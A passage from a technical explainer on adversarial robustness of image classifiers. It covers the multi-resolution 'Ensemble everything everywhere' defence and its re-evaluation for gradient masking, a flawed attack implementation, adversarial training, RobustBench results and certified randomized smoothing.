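Most of the defences so far either altered the input or combined several models. *Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) did both inside one network. The network received noisy copies of the image at four resolutions, made predictions from many of its layers instead of only the last, and combined them with a voting rule meant to ignore overconfident members. The paper reported robustness close to that of the best adversarially trained networks, without any adversarial training. Three months later, another team traced most of that robustness to gradient masking, although the first version of their attack contained a serious error.

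### Four resolutions in one input

The defence shrinks a CIFAR-10 image from 32 pixels a side to 16, 8 and 4, enlarges the small copies back to 32, and stacks them with the full-resolution copy. Each pixel position then has 12 values instead of three. Every copy gets its own random noise, a random shift of up to three pixels, and small changes in contrast and colour. The network classifies the whole stack at once, so its design is unchanged except for a wider first layer.

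Fort and Lakshminarayanan took the idea from human vision. The eye constantly makes small movements and sees most of a scene at low resolution. They suggest that people are hard to fool partly because they judge an object from many slightly different views, whereas a classifier usually gets one sharp, still picture.

Shrinking an image averages its pixels, so each value in the 4-by-4 copy summarises a block of about 64 pixels. If a perturbation raises half of a block by eight brightness levels and lowers the other half by the same amount, the average stays the same. An attacker can still shift the whole block in one direction, but the small copy has only 48 values, compared with 3,072 at full resolution, so there are fewer small changes to add up. But the stack also includes the full-resolution copy, so fine patterns can still influence the answer if the network learns to use them.

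Whether the network becomes robust seems to depend on how it is trained. The researchers started with a ResNet-152, a very deep network already trained on ImageNet, and fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. High learning rates could give good accuracy on clean images, but only low ones also gave much robustness. In one run, robust accuracy peaked early and then declined.

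### Predictions from intermediate layers

Fort and Lakshminarayanan fitted a linear classifier, called a probe, to each layer's output to get a prediction from that layer. They then attacked only the network's final answer, on 128 images with perturbations of at most 8/255. The probes on all but the last few layers lost little accuracy, and the attacker's target class became likely only near the end of the network. For example, if the attack made the network classify a dog as a car, the probes on most layers still predicted "dog".

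They also attacked the probes one layer at a time. Each attack reduced the targeted layer's accuracy to zero but left the accuracy of distant layers mostly intact. The layers fell roughly into early, middle and late groups, and attacks on one group generally did not fool the others.

This is weak evidence against the feature account. The attack only had to change the final answer, which it could do without adding patterns that the earlier probes use. For defence, the finding is similar to low transfer between submodels, which didn't protect the ensemble that Liao and colleagues attacked as a whole. An attacker can likewise target several layers of this network together.

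### How CrossMax combines the predictions

Fort and Lakshminarayanan designed CrossMax to stop one overconfident member from swaying the result. They borrowed the idea from the Vickrey auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, so bidders gain nothing by exaggerating their bids.

Let $Z_{ic}$ be the score that member $i$ gives to class $c$. CrossMax computes

$$\hat Z_{ic} = Z_{ic} - \max_{c'} Z_{ic'}, \qquad \tilde Z_{ic} = \hat Z_{ic} - \max_{i'} \hat Z_{i'c}, \qquad Y_c = \mathrm{median}_i\ \tilde Z_{ic}$$

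The first step subtracts each member's highest score from all of its scores, which stops a member from dominating with very large scores. The second subtracts the highest remaining score in each class from all the scores for that class, so that a class can't win because one member scored it unusually high. The ensemble then picks the class with the highest median score.

Suppose three members score an image of a dog, and an attack has fooled the third. The scores are in the order dog, car, cat.

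| Member | Original scores | After the first step | After the second step |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4, 1, 0 | 0, −3, −4 | 0, −3, −1 |
| Second | 3, 2, 0 | 0, −1, −3 | 0, −1, 0 |
| Third (fooled) | 1, 20, 0 | −19, 0, −20 | −19, 0, −17 |
| Combined | Mean: 2.7, 7.7, 0 | – | Median: 0, −1, −1 |

The mean picks "car" because of the third member's score of 20. CrossMax picks "dog".

A plain median of the original scores would also pick "dog" here, with a score of 3 against 2, so the evidence for the two subtractions comes from experiments. In an ensemble of ten ResNet-18s attacked with a budget of 4/255, robust accuracy was 4% with a plain median and 22% with CrossMax. It was 0% when the two subtractions were done in the opposite order.

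The subtractions seem unlikely to add much protection. After the second step, no value can be above zero. If more than half of the members rank "car" first, the median for "car" is exactly zero, so "dog" can at best tie with it. A perturbation that fools most members into the same wrong class therefore defeats CrossMax, just as it would defeat a majority vote. For the vote among layers, Fort and Lakshminarayanan replaced the median with the third-highest value because early layers are less accurate. An attacker can then force at least a tie by making only three layers rank the wrong class first.

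CrossMax makes the attacker's search harder. In the example, raising the first member's score for "car" from 1 to 2 doesn't change the combined result, because the second member supplies the median. The gradient therefore gives an attack no reason to target the first member, even though fooling that member completely would win the vote. Fort and Lakshminarayanan describe a cat-and-mouse effect, in which the member that matters keeps changing during the attack. They count this as a strength, but it can also be a form of gradient masking.

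### The reported robustness

They tested the defence at 8/255 with the version of AutoAttack meant for random networks. For each dataset, the table gives the robust accuracy they report and the lower accuracy they list after the last attack in the suite. They describe the first as the accuracy when the attacked images go back through the network.

| Network | CIFAR-10, reported | CIFAR-10, after the last attack | CIFAR-100, reported | CIFAR-100, after the last attack |
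|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four resolutions | 41.4% | 21.9% | 25.0% | 13.3% |
| Four resolutions, vote among layers | 53.1% | 43.8% | 46.3% | 30.1% |
| Four resolutions, vote among three checkpoints | 68.0% | 59.4% | 47.7% | 37.5% |
| Three networks, each with a vote among layers | 71.9% | 68.8% | 48.2% | 37.3% |
| Best adversarially trained network at the time | 73.7% | – | 42.7% | – |

The headline robust accuracies of about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 come from three networks combined, while a single network reached 53% and 46%. Clean accuracy for the three-network version was 90.2% on CIFAR-10 and 67.7% on CIFAR-100. A little adversarial training raised robust accuracy to 78.1% and 51.3%.

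The two counts probably differ because of the randomness, since an image misclassified once during the attack may be classified correctly on the next run. On CIFAR-100, the network leads the best adversarially trained network by about five points under one count and trails it by about five under the other. The CIFAR-10 figures come from only 128 images, so they are uncertain by roughly eight points either way.

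The gain in the third row should have raised suspicion. The three checkpoints, which are copies of the network saved during training, came from the last three epochs of a single run. They must share nearly all of their weaknesses, yet voting among them raised the CIFAR-10 figure from 41.4% to 68.0%, a gain Fort and Lakshminarayanan call somewhat surprising. The ordinary ensembles that Yang and colleagues tested gained almost nothing from extra members, even though their members came from separate training runs. Gradient masking is therefore a more likely cause of the checkpoints' gain than real diversity.

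To test for gradient masking, they took a CIFAR-100 network with light adversarial training and replaced its final ranking step with an ordinary mean. Robust accuracy fell from 57.8% to 39.1%. They reasoned that accuracy would have collapsed if the ranking step had been hiding gradients. But the random noise, the shifts and the two subtractions were still in place, and any of them could have misled the attack.

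### Attack images that people can read

Fort and Lakshminarayanan also gave visual evidence for the defence. When they changed an image by gradient descent towards another class, the result often looked like that class to a person. The attack turned a pear into two apples by drawing an edge down the middle, and a white cloud into snow on a mountain. Starting from plain grey, it produced recognisable pictures of CIFAR-100 classes. The same procedure produced noise for an ordinary network and only suggestive patterns for an adversarially trained one.

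They proposed an Interpretability-Robustness Hypothesis: a model will be robust if the adversarial attacks on it typically look meaningful to people. The idea is appealing because a network that changes its answer only when the content of the picture changes has no adversarial examples in the usual sense.

However, the demonstrations allowed far larger changes than the robustness tests did. Each pixel value in the pear and cloud images could change by up to 128 brightness levels, 16 times the usual limit. Even if an image looks like an apple after a large, gradual change, that can't rule out that a much smaller, meaningless change would also have produced the answer "apple".

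### The re-evaluation

Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues reported in *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* (November 2024) that the defence is not robust. Their team included Carlini and Tramèr, who had broken many earlier defences. They found that the loss surface around an image was very spiky, so the gradient at one point was a poor guide to the loss a short step away.

They also measured how often the attack found adversarial examples known to exist. The test alters a network slightly so that every image has an adversarial example within the budget, so a sound attack should succeed every time. The pass rate was only 60%, so the attack's failure on an image is only weak evidence that the network is robust there.

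Their own attack combined two familiar techniques, averaging gradients over the random noise and shifts, as in Expectation over Transformation, and skipping the CrossMax step when searching for a perturbation. The arithmetic above suggests why this should work, since a perturbation that makes enough members agree on the wrong class will usually make the combined vote choose that class too.

| Dataset | Robust accuracy before | Robust accuracy under the new attack |
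|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 61.8% | 10.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 47.9% | 13.6% |

These are the corrected figures, from February 2025, for 100 images and ten runs. With so few images, each figure could be off by several points, but the drops are much larger than that.

### The error in the first attack

The first version had reported robust accuracies near zero. In *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, Fort (2025) explains that he found the mistake after he tried to reproduce the attack with his own code, got inconsistent results, and then examined the other team's code.

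The attack ran in up to 20 rounds. Within a round, the code correctly kept the image within 8/255 of its starting point. But each round started from the previous round's output instead of the original image $x_0$, so after $n$ rounds the limit was

$$\|x_n - x_0\|_\infty \le n \cdot \frac{8}{255}$$

When Fort ran the code, the perturbation reached about 15.8/255 after two rounds and 30.5/255 after four. Twenty rounds allowed up to 160/255, enough noise to hide the picture. He reported the problem just before the NeurIPS conference in December 2024. Zhang agreed with his assessment by e-mail, and Tramèr apologised publicly two days later.

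Checking the largest difference between the final and original images would have revealed this. Researchers usually worry that an attack is too weak and makes a defence look good, as happened with the Barrage of Random Transforms. An attack that exceeds its perturbation limit instead makes a defence look weaker than it is, and accuracy near zero is easy to believe because attacks have reduced so many earlier defences to that level.

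Fort also argued that the defence is still meaningfully robust. He ran adaptive attacks within the proper limit on a version that uses all 54 layers of the ResNet-152, and measured a preliminary robust accuracy above 20% on CIFAR-100. He said the other team had attacked a weaker version from a quick public demonstration. The two results are compatible because they concern different networks and attacks. But an accuracy just above 20% would be less than half the 46% originally reported for a single network, and a stronger attack could lower it. Neither test covered the three-network version behind the 72% claim.

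The defence paper appeared at a NeurIPS 2024 workshop. ML Anthology, an online index of machine-learning papers, lists no later version among Fort's publications, so his January 2025 note seems to be his latest answer to the criticism.

### When the attack changes what people see

Fort's note also claims that some successful attacks on the stronger network shouldn't count as failures. At a lecture in Lausanne in November 2024, he showed the audience two attacked images and a short list of classes. Most people called the altered house a road and the altered sea a mountain, as the network had.

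An image that people see as another class isn't an adversarial example, even if the perturbation is within the budget. In pictures of 32 by 32 pixels, a few faint edges can change what a shape looks like, so the budget may be a poor stand-in for human judgement.

Two images are far too few to estimate how often this happens. Fort chose them himself, and the audience could pick only from a limited list. He doesn't report what the same people would have called the unaltered pictures. A better experiment would show many people both the original and attacked versions of randomly chosen images, let them name any class, and count how many of the attacks that fooled the network also changed people's answers. Until someone does this, the observation can't account for much of the fall in robust accuracy.

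### What survives

The corrected attack left robust accuracies of 10.9% and 13.6%, while an ordinary network has almost none at this budget. Processing several resolutions at once may therefore give a little real protection. However, both figures are upper bounds, and the CIFAR-10 figure is about what Yang and colleagues got from eight DVERGE submodels.

The multi-resolution idea has proved more useful for making images. Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, used it to generate pictures from CLIP, the model that matches images to text, without training a generator. They write the image as a sum of components $P_r$, each $r$ by $r$ pixels:

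$$I = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\tanh\left(\sum_{r} \mathrm{resize}_{224}(P_r)\right)$$

The resolutions run from 1 by 1 to 224 by 224, and the tanh function keeps pixel values between 0 and 1. Gradient ascent adjusts all the components together to bring CLIP's representation of the image closer to its representation of a written description. Each of the 100 steps averages over 32 randomly shifted and noisy copies of the image.

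When the same search changes only the pixels of the full-size image, it produces an image that looks like noise but that CLIP still matches closely to the text. Adding the shifts, noise and several CLIP models brings some structure, and adding the components at all resolutions gives a coherent picture. Fort and Whitaker use the method to edit photographs, transfer styles, and rebuild an image from the 512 numbers that CLIP assigns to it. CLIP tends to give higher scores to images with the description written in them, so the researchers subtract some similarity to the phrase "Optical Character Recognition". Some CLIP models work badly as generators for no obvious reason.

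Multi-resolution perturbations also transfer well to other models. Fort and Lakshminarayanan used open copies of CLIP to alter a photograph of a sea turtle so that it matched the text "a cannon". At a perturbation size of 30/255, GPT-4, Bing Copilot and Claude 3 Opus all described a cannon, while Gemini Advanced did so only at 70/255. None of the four made the mistake at 20/255, which is well above the usual limit.

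These results undermine the Interpretability-Robustness Hypothesis more directly than the broken defence does. CLIP is easy to fool with small pixel changes, as Fort and Whitaker acknowledge, yet an attack on it produces readable pictures once the search uses many resolutions. The readability must come largely from how the attack builds the image. Something similar probably happened with the defence. It shrinks its copies of the image before they enter the network, so the gradient passes back through the shrinking step and is smoothed over blocks of pixels. An attack that follows this gradient will tend to draw broad shapes, whether or not a small, meaningless perturbation would also fool the network.

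## What holds up against adaptive attacks: adversarial training and certified voting

Like nearly every defence before it, the multi-resolution defence lost most of its claimed robustness to an adaptive attack. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024), the corrected version of the paper that broke it, lists three approaches that have lasted. Adversarial training trains a network on attacks against itself. Certification calculates a limit on what any attack within the perturbation budget could do. Randomized smoothing takes a vote among the network's predictions on noisy copies of the input, with a mathematical guarantee. Adversarial training offers no guarantee, but other defences are measured against it because it gives the highest robust accuracy at the usual budgets.

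### Training on the worst case

Adversarial training looks for weights $w$ that still give a low average loss after an attacker has changed each training image:

$$\min_w\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L\left(f_w(x+\delta),\, y\right)\right]$$

Nobody can solve the inner maximum exactly for a deep network, so the training program approximates it by running a short attack on each batch of images, often ten steps of projected gradient descent. It then updates the weights once to lower the loss on the attacked images with their correct labels. Each update makes the old perturbations out of date, so the program has to compute new ones, and training takes roughly ten times as much computation as usual.

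For a linear classifier with labels of +1 and −1, the inner maximum has an exact answer. The best attack lowers the score for the correct class by $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights, so adversarial training works with

$$y\,w^\top x - \epsilon\,\|w\|_1$$

where ordinary training would use only $y\,w^\top x$. In the example with 3,072 weights of size 0.01, the deduction is 0.96. Each input adds to the score in proportion to its average agreement with the label, and gives the attacker an advantage in proportion to $\epsilon$. A weight is worth having, on average, only if the agreement is larger than $\epsilon$.

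Adversarial training produces an ordinary network with different weights. It has no random or input-cleaning step to disrupt an attack, so a standard gradient attack is already close to an adaptive one.

### The current scores

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2021) is a public leaderboard that tests networks with AutoAttack. It accepts only defences that have usable gradients, no randomness and no optimisation loop when they classify an image. Croce and colleagues argue that defences that break these rules often make gradient attacks harder without making the network more robust. The rules exclude random transformations and diffusion purification, but they make a standard test much more trustworthy for the networks that remain.

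The table gives the best results on the leaderboard, or a newer paper's result where that is higher. The ImageNet results are from early 2025 or earlier.

| Dataset and L-infinity budget | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Leaderboard best | 93.68% | 73.71% |
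| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wu and colleagues | 95.76% | 74.97% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | Leaderboard best | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | Wu and colleagues | 82.45% | 44.07% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Ordinary training (ResNet-50) | 76.52% | 0.0% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Leaderboard best | 78.62% | 59.68% |

Wu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, ran AutoAttack on their own networks. They claim a lead of 3.9 points on CIFAR-10, but that is over an older leaderboard entry, and their lead over the best entry in the table is about 1.3 points.

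Stronger attacks have barely changed the scores of plain adversarially trained networks. A newer attack called MALT lowered the best CIFAR-100 result on RobustBench from 42.67% to 42.66%. Extra components have held up less well. MeanSparse, an operator added to the best CIFAR-10 network after training, seemed to raise its robust accuracy from 73.71% to 75.28%, but an attack adapted to the operator lowered it to 73.10%, below the original network's score.

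Defences without adversarial training do poorly against adaptive attacks. On CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 8/255, random transformations kept about 30% accuracy under the strongest attack, and an ensemble of eight DVERGE submodels kept about 11%. Diffusion purification kept between 46% and 59% when the attacker averaged over its noise. The low end of that range is close to the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network.

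Most of the progress since then has come from more training images and larger networks. Wu and colleagues varied the share of training images produced by a diffusion model. A vision transformer trained only on the original CIFAR-10 images classified 77.16% of clean images correctly, and 56.85% under a 40-step projected gradient descent attack. When 90% of the training images were synthetic, clean accuracy rose to 94.40% and robust accuracy to 73.77%. The rest of their gain came from a larger network and a much longer training run.

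Under attack, networks still mislabel a quarter of CIFAR-10 images and two fifths of ImageNet images, even though the ImageNet attacker has only half the perturbation budget. Salvatore and colleagues think networks are still far less robust than human vision after a decade of work.

### Why it works, on each account

On the off-manifold account, ordinary training never corrects the network's predictions for inputs just beside the natural images. Adversarial training adds labelled examples there, which pushes the decision boundary away from the natural images. With more training images, the network is corrected in more places, so a new photograph is more likely to be near one of them. This would explain why synthetic images help so much.

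The feature account explains adversarial training by the same arithmetic as the linear example. The inner maximum reverses fragile patterns, so the network can't lower its loss by relying on them. The account also predicts some loss of clean accuracy, because those patterns help on ordinary photographs. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 on Croce and colleagues' ImageNet list has a clean accuracy of 64.02%, 12.5 points below that of an ordinary ResNet-50. On CIFAR-10, a network adversarially trained with 20 million synthetic images is only 2.3 points less accurate than an ordinary network of the same design. That comparison understates the accuracy lost to adversarial training, because the ordinary network had no synthetic images.

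If adversarial examples are bugs of one set of weights, adversarial training finds and repairs them. Each repair can create new bugs, which is another reason to repeat the attack after every update. On Gorton and Lewis's account, the network would also store fewer overlapping features after this training, leaving less interference for an attack to exploit.

Every account can explain why adversarial training works, so its success is poor evidence for any one of them. Its side effects are slightly more informative. Liu and Wei cite several studies in which training against one attack made networks less robust to other kinds of perturbation. Croce and colleagues also found that adversarially trained networks do poorly in fog, as Hendrycks and Gilmer had pointed out. On CIFAR-10 images with the heaviest grade of artificial fog, an ordinary network was right 74.4% of the time, while three adversarially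 trained networks were right between 22.0% and 38.8% of the time. Adversarial training does help on average across many kinds of corruption. Still, these losses fit the view that it makes networks exchange one set of patterns for another better than the view that it repairs a general weakness.

### A vote with a proof

Randomized smoothing adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to many copies of the image, classifies each copy with a base classifier, and returns the most common class. It resembles the random defences that failed, but its security does not depend on misleading the attacker.

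Let $p_A$ be the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common class, and $p_B$ the probability for the runner-up. In 2019 Cohen and colleagues proved that no perturbation with an L2 length below

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

can change the result of the vote. As before, $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations.

The proof gets its force from the overlap between two clouds of noise. A perturbation $\delta$ moves the centre of the cloud of noisy copies without changing its shape. If $\delta$ is short compared with $\sigma$, the old and new clouds largely coincide, so any set of images that contains most of the old cloud must also contain much of the new one. A standard result in statistics, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, identifies the worst case, in which a flat boundary at right angles to $\delta$ separates the classes.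 The winner's probability then falls to

$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right)$$

and the runner-up's can rise by the same number of standard deviations. The two meet when the length of $\delta$ reaches $R$.

Suppose $\sigma$ is 0.5, $p_A$ is 0.9 and $p_B$ is 0.1. Since $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)$ is about 1.28 and $\Phi^{-1}(0.1)$ is about −1.28, the radius is $0.25 \times 2.56$, or about 0.64. At worst, a perturbation of length 0.3 lowers the winner's probability to 0.75 and raises the runner-up's to 0.25, and a perturbation of length 0.64 brings both to 0.5.

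This argument holds regardless of how the base classifier works or what the attacker knows, so the guarantee covers adaptive attacks within the radius. It also holds even if every proposed explanation of adversarial examples is wrong.

The formula also agrees with the earlier finding that noise does not help a linear classifier. In the running example, an image with a score of +0.5 is at an L2 distance of 0.90 from the boundary, and the formula gives that same radius at any noise level. The attack at 8/255 has an L2 length of 1.74, so it still succeeds.

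### What the guarantee costs

An L2 radius covers only small changes when the attacker can alter every pixel value. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by the same amount produces a change whose L2 length is $\sqrt{3072}$, or about 55.4, times that amount. A radius of 0.64 therefore guarantees an L-infinity budget of only 0.0116, or about 3/255, which is well below 8/255. For an ImageNet photograph with 150,528 values, the same radius guarantees less than half a brightness level. Larger pictures let a network average out more of the noise, so the defender may be able to raise $\sigma$ and regain part of the lost L-infinity budget.

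Raising $\sigma$ increases the radius for a given $p_A$, but it also obscures the image. At $\sigma = 0.5$, the noise has a standard deviation of about 128 brightness levels, half the distance from black to white. The base classifier makes more mistakes on such noisy copies, which lowers clean accuracy and usually $p_A$ too. To guarantee 8/255 on CIFAR-10 at this noise level, the base classifier would have to assign the winning class to 99.975% of noisy copies, or all but about one in 4,000.

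The defender also has to estimate these probabilities by running the base classifier many times. Zhang and colleagues give 1,000 predictions as a typical number. Even if all 1,000 agree, the defender can conclude with 99.9% confidence only that $p_A$ is at least 0.993. With $\sigma$ at 0.5, that limits the radius to about 1.23. A guarantee of 8/255 would take about 27,000 predictions, all agreeing. The guarantee is also probabilistic, because the sample has a small chance of being misleading.

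Certification methods that compute bounds on the network's output don't need sampling, but using them has meant lower accuracy. RobustBench lists a small CIFAR-10 network with a proven robust accuracy of 32.24% at 8/255. Its accuracy under AutoAttack is 32.64%, so the proven bound is nearly as tight as it could be. Its clean accuracy is only 44.73%, about half that of the best adversarially trained networks.

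### Denoising before the vote

An ordinary classifier does badly on very noisy images, so early versions of smoothing trained a classifier on noisy images. Denoised smoothing instead puts a denoiser in front of an ordinary classifier. The theorem holds for any base classifier, and the denoiser and classifier together count as one base classifier. A better denoiser makes more of the copies agree, which raises $p_A$ and therefore the radius.

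Diffusion models are trained to remove this kind of noise. The defender picks the time $t$ at which the model was trained on the same ratio of noise to image. A $\sigma$ of 0.5 for pixel values between 0 and 1 becomes 1 when the pixels are rescaled to the usual diffusion range of −1 to 1, so the matching time is when $\bar\alpha_t$ is 0.5 and image and noise have equal weight. The defender multiplies each noisy copy by $\sqrt{0.5}$, denoises it and classifies the result. Diffusion purification uses similar parts, but it has no guarantee because it doesn't count votes over a known distribution of noise.

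Liu and Wei credit Carlini and colleagues with showing that diffusion denoisers give useful certified robustness without a specially trained classifier. The standard measure is certified accuracy, the share of test images for which the vote is correct and guaranteed not to change under any perturbation within a given radius. In 2022 Carlini and colleagues reported a certified accuracy of 71% on ImageNet at an L2 radius of 0.5, 14 percentage points above the previous best.

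The certified 71% is not comparable with the 59.68% for adversarial training, which was measured against much larger perturbations. A change of 4/255 to every value of an ImageNet photograph has an L2 length of about 6.1, twelve times the certified radius of 0.5. Spread evenly over the photograph, a perturbation of length 0.5 changes each value by a third of a brightness level. The certified figure is also a lower bound that no future attack can reduce, apart from the small sampling risk, while the figure for adversarial training is an upper bound that stronger attacks could lower.

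### What the radius covers

The vote is guaranteed to stay the same within the radius. If a clean photograph of a dog gets the vote "dog" with a radius of 0.64, then every attacked version within that distance also gets "dog", including versions that would fool the base classifier on its own. The guarantee also applies to wrong votes, so a dog classified as "cat" stays "cat" throughout the certified radius. Certified accuracy counts only correct votes, which is possible only because researchers know the true labels of their test images.

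A defender can compute a certified radius around an unfamiliar image but can't tell whether someone has already altered it. If the alteration was smaller than the radius, the original would have received the same label; otherwise, the guarantee doesn't cover the original. The altered image may lie so far inside the wrong class's region that nearly all its noisy copies get the same wrong label, which gives that label a large certified radius.
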